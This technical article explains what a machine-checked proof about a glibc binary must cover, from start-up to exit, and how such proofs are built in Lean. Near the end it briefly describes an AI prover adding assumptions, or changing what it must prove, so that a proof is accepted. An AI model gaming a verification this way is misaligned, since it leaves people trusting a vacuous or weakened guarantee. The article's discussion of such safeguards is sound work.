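glibc contains several versions of routines such as `strcmp`, which compares two strings, and `memcpy`, which copies memory. Each version suits a different kind of processor. The mechanism for choosing among them is called IFUNC, for "indirect function". For every such routine, the binary contains a resolver, which is a small function that looks at the processor features and returns the address of the best version. It also contains a slot in memory for that address. `apply_irel` goes through a list of resolvers, calls each one and writes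 the result into its slot. From then on, a call to `strcmp` jumps to whatever address is in the slot for `strcmp`.

Because the jump is indirect, a wrong value in the slot could send execution anywhere. The proof therefore has to establish which address the resolver returns and that no later write changes the slot. It must also show that start-up never calls one of these routines before `apply_irel` has filled in its slot. On another type of processor, the slots could hold other addresses, and the proof would need to cover other versions of the routines.

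According to a comment in the GNU C Library (glibc), resolvers can't use thread-local storage by default because it doesn't exist yet when they run. The library's *libc-start.h* keeps this order for x86. On some other architectures, such as PowerPC, glibc sets up thread-local storage before it calls the resolvers, so that they can read processor information from it. The x86 order lets the code that sets up thread-local storage safely call routines like `memcpy`, because their slots are already filled.

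#### Thread-local storage and the guards

Thread-local storage gives each thread its own copy of certain variables. The best-known one is `errno`, where the library records why a call failed. glibc uses thread-local storage even in programs with a single thread. During start-up, it finds the variables' initial values through the program headers, gets a block of memory from the kernel and copies the values there. It then makes a system call to set the base of the register `fs` to the block's address. After that, instructions find these variables by their offset from that base.

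The block's address can differ between runs because the kernel chooses where the memory starts. A proof must therefore show, for every address the kernel may choose, that the block doesn't overlap anything else. It must also show that no instruction uses a thread-local variable before the base is set, since that instruction would read from the wrong address.

glibc next takes the 16 random bytes from the auxiliary vector and turns them into two secret values. One is the stack guard. A function compiled with stack protection copies the guard onto the stack when it starts and compares the copy with the original before it returns. If an overflowing buffer has overwritten the copy, the program aborts. The proof can't use the guard's value, which is random, but it doesn't need to. It only has to show that nothing has changed the copy in the meantime, which amounts to showing that no such overflow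 happened.

The other value is the pointer guard, which makes it harder for attackers to replace the addresses of functions that glibc stores for later. Before `main`, glibc registers a clean-up function, `call_fini`, to run at exit. It stores that function's address p in scrambled form, using the guard g:

```
stored    = rotate_left(p xor g, 17)
recovered = rotate_right(stored, 17) xor g
```

Rotating right by 17 places undoes the left rotation, and the second `xor` with g cancels the first, so the recovered address is p for any value of g. The proof needs this small theorem because, without it, the run would reach a jump at exit whose destination was an unknown 64-bit number.

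In the last step before `main`, glibc runs the constructors, which are functions that the program or its libraries have marked to run first. The binary stores their addresses in two arrays, and glibc calls the functions in order. These calls are again indirect, but here the addresses are in the file, so the proof only has to show that no earlier instruction has changed them.

By this point, a static glibc program has typically made about a dozen system calls that the programmer did not ask for. Some obtain memory, while others register details about the thread, look up the path of the program's own file or get more random numbers. The model needs a rule for each call.

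#### Ten times as many instructions

musl's start-up code is much shorter. It sets up thread-local storage and a stack guard, and for ordinary programs it then goes on to the constructors. Only programs that run with extra privileges get a further check, which makes sure that standard input, standard output and standard error are open. glibc has a similar check for such programs, but musl has no tunables and no IFUNC resolvers.

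Leip found that plain C programs with glibc on x86 tend to execute around ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main` as those with musl on RISC-V, the combination that Anthropic used. The count includes each address once, however often a loop returns to it. It is a better guide to proof size than the total number of executed instructions, because one invariant covers all repetitions of a loop. But the comparison changes both the library and the processor, so it can't separate their effects. The library probably accounts for most of the difference, since many of glibc's steps have no counterpart in musl's start-up code.

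The count also understates the difference in difficulty, because an instruction that adds two registers counts the same as one that compares 32 pairs of bytes under a mask.

### How glibc compares two strings

glibc's start-up calls `strcmp`, for instance to check that an entry in the vDSO's table has the right name. In C, a string is a sequence of bytes that ends with a zero byte. `strcmp` returns zero if two strings are equal, and otherwise a positive or negative number that indicates which one comes later in the order of their byte values.

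musl's version goes through both strings one byte at a time until the bytes differ or the strings end, and then subtracts one byte from the other. Leip counts 14 instructions in it when compiled for RISC-V, including 4 jumps and 1 return. The version that glibc chose for the project's processor has 316 instructions, with 45 jumps and 12 returns. Programmers wrote it directly in assembly for speed. It is called the EVEX version, after the encoding of AVX-512 instructions, although it works on 256-bit registers, which hold 32 bytes each.

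#### Comparing 32 bytes at once

The GNU C Library's *strcmp-evex.S* first loads 32 bytes of the first string into a vector register. One instruction produces a mask with a 1 for every byte that isn't zero. Another compares those nonzero bytes with the bytes at the same positions in the second string. The result is a 32-bit number in which a bit is 1 if the two bytes at that position are equal and not zero. The first 0 therefore marks the first place where the strings differ or end.

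To find it, the code adds 1 to the number. Take the strings "cat" and "car", with the lowest bit on the left:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 to 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | c | a | t | zero | unknown |
| Second string | c | a | r | zero | unknown |
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | unknown |
| Mask plus 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | unchanged |

Adding 1 turns the leading 1s into 0s and the first 0 into a 1, as adding 1 to 1099 turns the 9s into 0s and changes the digit before them. Another instruction finds the lowest 1, here at position 2. The code then subtracts the bytes at that position, 116 for t and 114 for r, and returns 2. If all 32 bits are 1, the result wraps round to zero, and the code goes on to the next 32 bytes.

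The bytes after position 3 don't belong to either string and could hold anything, but the code still loads and compares them. The proof has to show that they can't affect the result. These bytes have no effect because the addition's carry stops at the first 0 and leaves all higher bits unchanged, and the search for the lowest 1 ends before reaching those bits. A proof about musl's version doesn't need this argument because that version never reads past the end of a string.

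#### Staying within mapped memory

Reading past the end can also crash the program. The kernel manages memory in pages of 4,096 bytes, and a process may have access to one page but not to the next. Suppose the string "cat" starts at position 4090 of a page. It takes up positions 4090 to 4093, including its final zero. Loading 32 bytes from position 4090 would also read the first 26 bytes of the next page. If the kernel has mapped nothing there, the processor raises a fault and the kernel kills the program, even though both strings were valid. Reading extra bytes from the same page is safe, because permissions apply to whole pages.

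The code therefore checks both addresses before it loads anything. Its fast path reads up to 128 bytes of each string, so each string must start at position 3968 of its page or earlier. To check both with one comparison, the code combines the addresses with a bitwise OR, keeps the lowest 12 bits, which give the position within a page, and compares the result with 3968. The OR of two numbers is never smaller than either of them, so if the result is at most 3968, both positions are too, and the loads are safe.

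A high OR doesn't mean that either position is near the end of a page. Positions 2048 and 2032 are both far from the end, but their OR is 4080, so the code takes the slow path unnecessarily. This wastes a little time but does no harm, as long as the slow path also works for strings in the middle of a page. The slow path uses narrower loads where necessary, down to single bytes.

A proof has to connect address arithmetic with the model's record of mapped memory. It starts from the assumption that every byte of each string, including the terminating zero, is in readable memory. Read permission applies to whole pages, so every other byte on those pages is readable too. The proof must then show that each load stays on pages that contain part of the string. The addresses of strings on the stack change from run to run, so the proof has to consider both the fast and the slow path for them. A name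 in the vDSO has the same position within its page in every run, because the vDSO starts at the beginning of a page and the theorem fixes its contents.

#### The loop for long strings

Strings that agree for the first 128 bytes reach the main loop, which compares 128 bytes per pass. Before entering the loop, the code rounds the first string's address down to a multiple of 128 and moves the second string's address back by the same amount. Some bytes get compared twice, but a block of the first string never crosses a page boundary, because the page size of 4,096 bytes is a multiple of 128. The second string may have any alignment, so the code uses a register to track how far it is from the next page. When a block would cross the boundary, the code jumps out of the loop to handle that block separately.

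Inside the loop, the code looks for a zero byte by taking the minimum of four vectors, position by position. The result contains a zero exactly when at least one of the four did. The code finds differences with `xor`, which gives zero for equal bytes, and merges the results with an instruction that can compute any logical function of three bits, specified by an 8-bit number in the instruction. Combining the checks this way leaves a single jump per 128 bytes, which is why the code is fast.

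The code for page boundaries also sometimes swaps the two strings, which gives the result the wrong sign, so the register `r8` records whether a swap has happened. For a difference d, the code returns `(d xor r8) - r8`, which is d if `r8` is 0 and −d if `r8` is −1. The loop's invariant must therefore include which string is which, as well as the facts that all earlier bytes were equal and nonzero and that the distance to the next page is correct.

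A proof about start-up alone might avoid some of this work. The names in the vDSO are short, so if glibc compares only names like these, the proof could show that execution never reaches the main loop of `strcmp`. A theorem about `strcmp` that works for other programs has to cover all 316 instructions.

### main and the heap

A proof about the complete run must show, in its part about start-up, that when glibc calls `main` the stack pointer is correctly aligned, the arguments are in place and the library is ready for use. Goel and colleagues' word-count proof starts at that point and takes such facts as preconditions.

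Programs that need memory while running usually call `malloc`, which returns the address of a free block in an area called the heap. `malloc` gets its memory from the kernel with two system calls. `brk` moves the end of the heap upwards, and `mmap` creates a separate region elsewhere. Because system calls are slow, glibc requests at least 128 kB more from `brk` than it needs and hands out the rest in later `malloc` calls. By default, it uses `mmap` for single requests of about 128 kB or more.

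glibc keeps its records about the heap next to the program's own data. In front of each block, it stores the block's size in 8 bytes, and it rounds the total up to a multiple of 16, with a minimum of 32. A request for 24 bytes therefore takes up 32, and a request for 25 takes up 48. If a program writes 25 bytes into a block of 24, the last byte lands in the size field of the next block. Nothing happens at first, but a later call to `malloc` or `free` may read the wrong size and hand out memory that is already in use. Attackers have exploited this for decades.

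A proof about a program that uses the heap must show that `malloc` returns a block that doesn't overlap any other block in use, and that the program stays within the blocks it has received. These two parts of the proof depend on each other. `malloc` works correctly only if its records are intact, so the invariant has to describe those records, including the lists of free blocks, and every write by the program has to preserve the invariant.

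If `brk` fails, glibc tries `mmap`, and if that fails too, `malloc` returns zero and the program has to handle the failure. Leip's assumption that the kernel never refuses memory removes these branches. The proof still requires that memory from `mmap` doesn't overlap the code, the stack or the heap, and that it contains zeros. On a real system, even a successful call doesn't guarantee that physical memory will be available. Linux normally assigns it only when the program first uses the memory, so it can grant more than the machine has and may later kill a process to free some. The model can't predict this from the state of one process.

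### Buffered input and output

A program can use the heap without calling `malloc` itself. Standard I/O functions such as `getchar` and `printf` keep data in buffers, and glibc normally allocates a buffer when the program first uses a stream.

`getchar` returns one character, but a system call for each character would be very slow. When the buffer for standard input is empty, glibc calls `read` to fill it, often with 4,096 bytes or more. The next calls to `getchar` take their characters from the buffer. Goel and colleagues' replacement for `getchar` had no buffer, but a proof about glibc's version must also account for how the kernel divides the input between calls to `read`. If the input is `ab`, a newline, `cd` and another newline, one call may return all six bytes, or two calls may return three each. The program should receive the same characters either way.

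An invariant expresses this. At any time during normal input,

```
bytes delivered by read = characters returned by getchar + bytes left in the buffer
```

where the plus sign means putting one sequence after another. Taking a character from the buffer moves it from the last part to the middle one. A successful `read` adds the same bytes to both sides. The equation therefore holds however the kernel divides the input, and it says nothing about what the bytes are. At the end of the input, `getchar` returns a special value that no ordinary character has. An error gives the same value, but glibc also records in the stream which of the two it was.

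`printf` places its text in a buffer, and glibc passes the contents to the kernel with `write`. Before the first output, glibc makes a system call to find out what standard output is. If it is a terminal, glibc normally sends the text after each newline so that the user sees it promptly. If it is a file or a pipe to another program, glibc waits until the buffer is full. The same program can therefore make different sequences of system calls with the same input, and the proof has to cover every sequence that the theorem's assumptions permit.

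`write` may also accept only part of the data. glibc then calls it again with the rest, until everything is written or an error occurs. This is another loop whose number of iterations depends on the kernel. The matching invariant for output is that, as long as no write has failed, the text printed so far equals the bytes the kernel has accepted followed by those in the buffer. A statement about what a program prints has to take the buffer into account, because the kernel receives none of the text until glibc calls `write`.

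glibc also stores in each stream the address of a table of functions, which it uses to choose the right code for filling or emptying the buffer. Every refill therefore involves an indirect call, and the proof has to show that the table's address is still the original one. This depends on the program's other writes. A buffer overflow somewhere else could change the address, so the proof about input and output can't stand apart from the proof about memory.

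### The exit

When `main` returns, glibc passes its return value to `exit`, which calls the clean-up functions that the program and the library have registered, starting with the most recent. `exit` unscrambles each function's address with the pointer guard before jumping to it. One of these functions is `call_fini`, which glibc registered before calling `main`. It calls the program's destructors, the counterparts of the constructors, in reverse order.

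`exit` then empties the output buffers. For a short program whose output goes to a file, this is often the first time any of its text reaches the kernel. If the program crashes before this point, text it has already "printed" is lost. A proof that every line reaches the file therefore has to cover this library code, which runs after `main` has finished.

The last system call is `exit_group`, which ends all of the process's threads and gives the parent process an exit status. Linux keeps only the lowest 8 bits of that status, so a program that returns 256 appears to have returned 0, the usual code for success. `exit_group` never returns, and in the model it has no next state.

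## What the theorem says and what it assumes

People who use a machine-checked theorem can study its statement and skip its proof. Langley (2026) points out in *We have proof automation now* that once the statement is correct, only the proof's existence matters, at least in theory.

Leip describes the theorem as covering every run, from `execve` to `exit_group`, that meets a list of assumptions. A run that reaches `main` ends in a way the theorem specifies. A run may instead get stuck or crash in glibc's start-up, but the theorem then limits what the process may have done by then, such as what it wrote to standard output.

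Leip calls the result "a meaningful security property" of the binary. The runs include heap allocation, input and output. Defining the acceptable endings takes some care, even for a very small program.

### An illustrative statement

The program below is a made-up example, not the one that Zellic and V12 verified. It reads a line and outputs `yes` if the line is the password `open`, and `no` otherwise.

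```
int main(void) {
    char line[16];
    if (fgets(line, sizeof line, stdin) == NULL) return 1;
    puts(strcmp(line, "open\n") == 0 ? "yes" : "no");
    return 0;
}
```

`fgets` reads up to 15 characters, stops early after a newline (`\n`), and adds a zero byte. It returns `NULL` if there is nothing to read or an error occurs.

An obvious specification is that the program prints `yes` if the line is `open` and `no` if it isn't. That specification is false. If someone sends the output to a file on a full disk, the kernel rejects the `write` and the file stays empty. If there is room for two more bytes, the file may end up with `ye`. The program ignores the result of `puts`, so it exits as if nothing had happened. Anyone trying to prove the obvious specification would get stuck at the failed `write` and have to change the statement, perhaps to this:

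```
Good(in, out):
    if in begins with "open\n":  out is a beginning of "yes\n"
    otherwise:                   out is a beginning of "no\n"
```

Here `in` stands for the bytes that `read` has delivered, and `out` for the bytes that the kernel has accepted on standard output. Both the empty text and the whole text count as a beginning. With `run(n, s)` again meaning the state after n steps from the starting state s, a theorem of the form Leip describes could be:

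```
For every starting state s that meets the assumptions, either
  (1) for some n, run(n, s) has exited and Good(in, out) holds; or
  (2) for some n, run(n, s) has crashed or got stuck,
      it has not reached main, and out is empty.
```

Since s includes whatever the outside world will supply, "every s" covers every input, every environment and every way the input can be split across calls to `read`.

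This statement rules out crashes once `main` has begun, because neither case allows them. It doesn't rule out every memory error, since a run would still end correctly if a stray write changed a byte that nothing reads again. Proving that the program never writes outside its own variables would need a separate statement about each step.

The statement also refers only to standard output. If an attacker exploited a buffer overflow to make the program delete a file and then exit normally, `Good` would still hold. The theorem might still rule this out, because if the model has no rule for the system call that deletes files, the run gets stuck there, and the statement doesn't allow a run to get stuck after `main` begins. A small model can make a theorem stronger than its text suggests. If someone later added a rule for that call, the same text would permit the deletion.

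Security properties are often weaker than `Good`. For example, one might require only that the program never prints `yes` unless the input begins with the password. A useless program that always prints `no` also satisfies this property, but it may still be worth proving because it includes the part of `Good` that an attacker would want to break.

### Failures before main

Leip's statement needs something like case (2) because start-up can fail for reasons unrelated to the program. glibc ends the process if the kernel rejects the system call that sets the base of `fs`, and a very low stack size limit can also make start-up crash. Zellic and V12 could exclude such failures only by assuming them away one by one or proving that they can't happen. Allowing them takes less work and does little harm for a property like the password check, because a process that ends before `main` hasn't read the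 user's line, and case (2) guarantees that it hasn't printed a reply.

Without the limit on output, a run could print `yes` and then crash, and still satisfy the theorem, because constructors run before `main` and can contain the program's own code. C++ programs use constructors to set up global objects, and some programs do substantial work there. If the theorem were strict only after `main` begins, much of such a program's behaviour would fall under the looser rule.

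Because of this exception, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the program ever works. A binary that crashed during start-up every time would satisfy case (2) on every run. Someone who relies on a program to raise an alarm would want to know that it starts, which this kind of theorem can't prove.

If the program crashes, the real process ends, so the limit on output applies to everything it did. But if a run gets stuck in the model, for instance at an instruction that the model omits, the real processor carries on, possibly into `main`, and the theorem covers only the steps up to that point. Allowing runs to get stuck is therefore harmless only if real start-ups don't get stuck in the model. Running the model from a starting state recorded on the test machine would check this for one run at a time.

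### Safety and termination

In 1977, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished two kinds of program property. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens. Any run that violates it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. A liveness property holds if something good eventually happens, such as the program finishing. No finite part of a run can disprove termination, since a program that has run for a billion steps may still stop at the next one.

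Many security properties are safety properties. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) concerns programs, such as web browsers, that run untrusted machine code within their own process. The untrusted code must never read or write the host program's memory. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes another safety property, which Linux maintainers requested for a driver called Binder. The driver must never sleep while in an "atomic context", a stretch of kernel code that must not pause. An existing tool catches most violations by following the possible paths through the code, but it can't handle cases where entering the atomic context depends on a value known only at run time, such as whether an attempt to take a lock succeeds. A proof can take that value into account.

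A theorem about how a program ends can be of either kind. Case (1) of the illustrative theorem says that for some n the program has exited and `Good` holds, which includes termination. A weaker version would say:

```
For every n, if run(n, s) has exited, then Good(in, out) holds.
```

This is a safety property. A program that loops forever never exits, so it satisfies the property however `Good` is defined. This weaker guarantee is called partial correctness, while total correctness also requires the program to terminate.

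An invariant is enough to prove that a loop does nothing wrong, but proving that it finishes also requires a measure, such as a whole number that gets smaller with each pass and can't fall below zero. In `fgets`, this could be the free space left in `line`. In glibc's loop around `write`, it is the number of bytes left to send, which falls on each pass only if the kernel accepts at least one byte. glibc leaves the loop on an error but not when `write` returns zero. If the model allowed the kernel to return zero forever, the program would have a run that never ends, and the stronger theorem would be false. Termination therefore depends more on the model of the kernel than safety does.

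Leip writes that every run that reaches `main` "ends in a specified way". Taken literally, this means that every such run ends and ends correctly. The only exceptions Leip mentions are runs that get stuck or crash during start-up, not runs that go on forever. But people sometimes use similar words for partial correctness, which only requires a run to be correct if it ends, so only the Lean statement can settle which is meant. Goel and colleagues' word-count theorem left no such doubt, because it gave the exact number of steps after which the program stops.

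Even the stronger version would not guarantee that a real process finishes in any particular time, because a model normally treats a system call as a single step. If the example program waits at a terminal and nobody types anything, the real `read` doesn't return, but in the model the call always has a result and the run continues to the next instruction.

### The assumptions

Andrews and Zhang's copy of the range function has a comment saying that every proof assumes the step isn't zero. A programmer can write `range(0, 10, 0)`, but Python raises an error before it calculates a length, so the surrounding code makes the assumption true. Leip's assumptions are about the machine and its settings, and the program can't enforce them. If one fails, the program may still work, but the theorem doesn't cover that run.

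Some assumptions come with any proof of this kind, and others are specific to the project. The Ethereum Foundation makes this distinction in an article about SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a RISC-V program ran correctly. The article lists two assumptions as standard: that Lean's proof checker works and that the Lean version of the RISC-V specification is accurate. It lists several assumptions specific to SP1 as nonstandard, such as the correctness of certain lookup tables. Leip names five assumptions specific to the Zellic and V12 project and mentions "a couple of other such conditions".

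#### The processor

The theorem assumes the processor of the virtual machine on which Zellic and V12 developed the proof. On a laptop without AVX-512, glibc chooses another version of `strcmp`, and the theorem doesn't apply. It might not apply even on a second virtual machine on the same computer, because the software that runs virtual machines can change the results of `cpuid`.

Covering more processors would take a lot of work but probably no new ideas. If all versions of a routine such as `strcmp` meet the same specification, proofs about the code that calls it can use that specification, whichever version runs. If start-up used ten routines with four versions each, 40 proofs about routines would then be enough, even though there could be up to 4^10, or about a million, combinations of versions. Some of these proofs would still be long, as the 316 instructions of the EVEX version of `strcmp`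 suggest. The proof would also have to allow for a range of cache sizes.

#### The vDSO

A kernel update can change the vDSO, and the theorem would then no longer apply to the binary, even if the binary hasn't changed. An administrator could make the theorem apply again by booting Linux with `vdso=0`, which turns off the vDSO, because it also covers running without one.

The assumption looks fairly easy to relax for programs that never use the vDSO's routines. These programs only search its table of names, so the proof could replace the exact image with a few conditions, for instance that the table has a valid format and lies entirely in readable memory. Programs that read the clock are harder to handle because they execute the vDSO's code, which reads data that the kernel may update at the same moment. A proof would have to include that code or assume that it behaves correctly.

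#### Requests for memory

The kernel refuses `brk` or `mmap` if the process would exceed its memory limits. A user can cause this with the shell command `ulimit -v`, which limits the total address space of any program started afterwards. Limits persist across `execve`, so an attacker can set them before starting a program that runs with more privileges than the attacker has, and make it run out of memory at a vulnerable moment. The theorem doesn't cover this attack.

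Changing the model would be simple, since `brk` and `mmap` only need one more possible result. Proving that glibc and the program handle that result correctly would be harder. If glibc can't allocate a normal buffer for standard input, it falls back to a one-byte buffer, and the example program would still give the right answer. A program that calls `malloc` directly needs its own response to a failure, and the specification has to define that response. For refusals during start-up, the existing exception might be enough, provided that glibc fails without printing anything on standard output.

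#### Interference from outside

A debugger can pause a process, change any byte of its memory and let it continue. In the example, it could change the stored line to `open` just before the comparison, and the program would reply `yes` to the wrong user. No proof about the binary can rule this out, so the theorem needs some assumption that nothing outside the program interferes with its memory.

Signals, which the kernel or another process sends to interrupt a program, are probably also excluded as interference. If a user presses Ctrl-C, the signal normally kills the process, so the real run is the first part of a run that the model covers. A safety property proved for every step would hold for that part too, with almost no extra work, but a theorem that the program always exits by itself would no longer hold. Signals that a program handles itself are much harder to include, because the handler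 can start between any two instructions and change data that the interrupted code was using.

#### Tunables

Starting the program with `GLIBC_TUNABLES=glibc.cpu.hwcaps=-AVX2` stops glibc from using AVX2. The theorem doesn't cover that run, even on the right processor, because glibc may choose other routines. Of the five assumptions, this is the easiest for a user to satisfy, because a script can remove the variable from the environment before it starts the program.

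Removing the assumption from the theorem is harder. A proof would have to show that glibc's parser handles any text safely, including text written by an attacker, and then cover what the settings do. Some settings hide processor features, so this assumption is hard to drop while the assumption about the processor remains.

### True but empty theorems

In logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. For example, "every natural number below zero is prime" is true because no natural number is below zero. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. A theorem about a program is vacuously true if no run can meet all its assumptions at once.

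This can happen through an ordinary mistake. When a Linux process starts, `rsp` is a multiple of 16. When one function has just called another, `rsp + 8` is a multiple of 16 instead, because the call has put an 8-byte return address on the stack. Suppose someone describing the start of a process includes both facts by accident. No number satisfies both, and Lean then accepts this:

```
theorem empty (rsp : Nat) (h1 : rsp % 16 = 0)
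    (h2 : (rsp + 8) % 16 = 0) : 2 + 2 = 5 := by omega
```

The theorem states that 2 + 2 = 5 for any `rsp` that meets both conditions. No `rsp` does, so this isn't an error in Lean. From the same two assumptions, one could also prove that the example program always prints `yes`, or that it never does.

Assumptions that are harmless for one program can also be contradictory for another. On 64-bit x86, a process normally has 2^47 bytes of address space, so a program that keeps requesting 2^30 bytes (1 GiB) from `mmap` and never returns any will run out of room after at most 2^17 = 131,072 requests. If the theorem assumes that the kernel never refuses a request, and the model requires every new region to be separate from the others, no run of this program can meet the assumptions, and anything could be proved about it. The password program makes only a few small requests, so the same assumption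 does not create a contradiction.

A proof checker gives no warning of any of this, and it can also miss misleading definitions. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven short Lean files that all build successfully, five of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the tricks work through definitions or types and pass every automated check, including a check by a separate proof checker written in Rust. A reader can find them only by examining the statement and the definitions it uses.

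The direct way to show that assumptions can hold is to give an example that meets them. For the stack pointer, with only the correct condition, this takes one line:

```
theorem possible : ∃ rsp : Nat, rsp % 16 = 0 := ⟨0, rfl⟩
```

It states that a suitable number exists and gives 0 as an example. For a whole program, one would construct a complete starting state from the binary, a sample environment, the recorded vDSO and the recorded `cpuid` results, then prove that this state meets every assumption about the start.

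An assumption such as "the kernel never refuses memory" concerns what happens after the starting state, so showing that it can hold takes a complete run in the model, with a specific input and specific results for each system call. For the password program, the run could begin with the input `open` and a newline, and end with `yes` on standard output. It would also show that at least one execution gets past start-up and reaches `main`. If the model always got stuck before `main`, Leip's theorem would still be true because of its exception for start-up, but it would establish nothing about the program's main work.

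Another check is to break the program on purpose. If someone swaps `yes` and `no` in the example, the theorem becomes false, and any attempt to prove it should fail. If a proof still succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other or the specification is too weak. A failed attempt doesn't rule out either problem, because the prover may have missed a proof that exists.

These checks matter more when AI writes the proofs, because adding an assumption may be the easiest way for a model to get a proof accepted. Chaudhuri and colleagues guard against this by accepting a proof only if Lean checks it against an already approved specification. Their rule prevents a proving agent from changing what it has to prove, but it doesn't help if the approved specification contains a contradiction. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the choice of assumptions as part of the new bottleneck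 now that proofs are easier to produce. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-generated Lean code before relying on it, and notes that nobody has yet done so systematically for OpenAI's October release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which came with Lean code.

Leip's assumptions describe a real test system with a particular processor and vDSO. Such a machine can exist, so the assumptions are unlikely to conflict with each other as Leip words them in English. Translating them into Lean could still introduce a conflict, as in the stack pointer example. A complete run in the model that satisfies the Lean versions would rule out such a conflict.

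## How proofs about machine code are built at this scale

Leip points out that proofs about software grow with the size and complexity of the code. People keep a proof about thousands of instructions manageable by dividing the program into pieces, proving a theorem about each piece and combining the theorems.

### Running code on unknown values

The basic technique is symbolic execution, which applies the model's step function to a state that contains unknowns. The registers then hold expressions instead of numbers. If `rax` starts with x and `rdx` with y, three instructions have this effect:

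```
addq %rdx, %rax      # rax = x + y
addq $8, %rax        # rax = x + y + 8
movq %rax, (%rdi)    # the 8 bytes at rdi hold x + y + 8
```

A proof assistant can derive a theorem about the whole block from this one symbolic run. The theorem covers every x, every y and every address in `rdi` where the program may write 8 bytes without overwriting the code. After three steps, those bytes and `rax` both hold x + y + 8 modulo 2^64, `rip` points to the next instruction, and nothing else has changed except the flags. Later proofs that reach the block apply this theorem in a single step, without decoding the instructions again or working through the states in between.

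A conditional jump splits the run into two cases. Ten such jumps in a row can produce 1,024 paths and forty can produce about a trillion, so following every path separately soon becomes impossible. Instead, a proof can state what holds where several paths meet and continue from that statement alone. The work then depends on the number of blocks rather than paths.

Symbolic execution alone can't handle a loop with an unknown number of passes because it never reaches the end, so the proof needs an invariant.

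### A string-length loop

C's `strlen` function returns the number of bytes in a string before the terminating zero. glibc uses vector instructions for this on modern processors, but a simple version needs only six instructions:

```
strlen: xorl %eax, %eax         # set rax to 0
top:    cmpb $0, (%rdi,%rax)    # compare the byte at rdi + rax with 0
        je   done               # if it is 0, jump to done
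        addq $1, %rax           # otherwise add 1 to rax
        jmp  top                # and check the next byte
done:   ret                     # return to the caller
```

By convention, the caller puts the string's address in `rdi` and finds the result in `rax`. The instruction that called the function has left a return address on the stack. A theorem about the function can take the form of a contract, which states what must hold before the call, what holds afterwards and what the function leaves alone:

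```
Precondition:   rip = strlen and rdi = s
                bytes s to s + L are readable
                byte s + L is 0, and all bytes from s up to it are not
                the 8 bytes at rsp are readable and hold the address r
Postcondition:  rip = r, rax = L, and rsp is 8 higher than before
Untouched:      all memory, and all registers except rax, rsp, rip
                and the flags
```

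The contract must hold for every s, L and r. For the string "cat", L is 3. The contract also assumes that the six instructions are in memory at their expected addresses.

The invariant describes the state each time execution reaches `top`:

```
rax ≤ L,  rdi = s,  and memory and rsp are the same as at the start
```

It holds on the first arrival because `xorl` has just set `rax` to 0, and 0 ≤ L for every L. (The instruction names only the lower 32 bits, but writing to those clears the upper 32.)

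Suppose the invariant holds at `top`, and let i be the current value of `rax`. Since i ≤ L, the byte at s + i is readable, so `cmpb` can't crash the program. There are two cases.

If the byte isn't zero, i can't equal L, because the byte at s + L is zero. So i < L, which means i + 1 ≤ L. The code adds 1 to `rax` and jumps back to `top`, where the invariant holds again. The addition can't wrap around, because every byte of the string is readable and a process normally has only 2^47 bytes of address space.

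If the byte is zero, i can't be less than L, because all bytes before s + L are nonzero. So i = L, and the code jumps to `done` with the right answer in `rax`. Since the stack hasn't changed, `ret` pops r and returns to the caller, so the postcondition holds.

The proof must also show that the loop ends. L − `rax` falls by 1 with each repetition and can't go below zero, so the loop must stop. The function executes exactly 4L + 4 instructions, or 16 for "cat".

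In Lean, the central step of the first case looks like this, if addresses are ordinary natural numbers and `m` gives the byte at each address:

```
theorem advance (m : Nat → Nat) (s i L : Nat) (h1 : i ≤ L)
    (h2 : m (s + L) = 0) (h3 : m (s + i) ≠ 0) : i + 1 ≤ L := by
  have h4 : i ≠ L := by intro h; subst h; exact h3 h2
  omega
```

The line with `h4` shows that i isn't L, since otherwise the same byte would be both zero and nonzero. `omega` does the rest.

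Without `rax ≤ L` in the invariant, the proof would fail at `cmpb`, because nothing would show that the byte is readable. With `rax < L` instead, it would fail for an empty string, because `rax` and `L` are both 0 when execution first reaches `top`. The hardest part of a proof about a loop is often finding an invariant that is true and strong enough to complete the proof.

### How callers use a contract

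A proof about a function that calls `strlen` shows that the precondition holds, then continues at the return address with L in `rax`, without going through the loop again. The same theorem can be used for every call to `strlen` in the program. A contract for a glibc routine can also be reused for other programs that contain the routine, provided that the proof doesn't depend on the address where the linker placed it.

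A contract also has to cover the memory a function leaves unchanged. If it specified only the result in `rax`, a counter that the caller keeps in memory could have any value after the call, and the caller's proof could not continue. The contract for a function that writes to memory therefore has to specify where it writes. For instance, `memcpy` may change the n bytes at its destination and some of the stack below the caller's data, and the caller's proof then shows that the counter is outside those regions.

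Bockenek (2023), in *Low-Level Static Analysis for Memory Usage and Control Flow Recovery*, describes information about which memory a function uses as an important basis for building proofs from parts. No algorithm can determine this for every function, so full automation fails on many interesting ones, while proving everything by hand doesn't scale. Much of the research since 2000 has looked for methods between these two extremes.

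### Decompilation into logic

The proof about `strlen` combined two kinds of reasoning. Some of it was about strings, and the rest was about flags, jumps and the stack. In 2012, Myreen, Gordon and Slind, in *Decompilation into Logic — Improved*, presented a tool that does the second kind automatically. It works in the proof assistant HOL4. The tool translates machine code into a mathematical function and proves that the code computes it. Their first example is a loop of four ARM instructions that adds up an array. In the same form, the loop in `strlen` would become:

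```
len(ok, rax, rdi, m) =
    let ok = ok and readable(rdi + rax, m) in
    if m(rdi + rax) = 0 then (ok, rax, rdi, m)
    else len(ok, rax + 1, rdi, m)
```

The flags and the instruction pointer no longer appear. The component `ok` collects the conditions for the code to run correctly, here that each byte is readable. The tool also produces a theorem, which Myreen and colleagues call a certificate theorem, stating that whenever the function returns a result with `ok` true, the machine code reaches the corresponding state. Anything someone then proves about `len` also holds for the code.

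Someone still needs the invariant to prove by induction that `len` returns L, and must also prove that the loop terminates. A logic can't accept every definition that calls itself, because some are contradictory. Myreen and colleagues used a loop operator that is safe to define without a termination proof, and made termination one of the conditions in `ok`.

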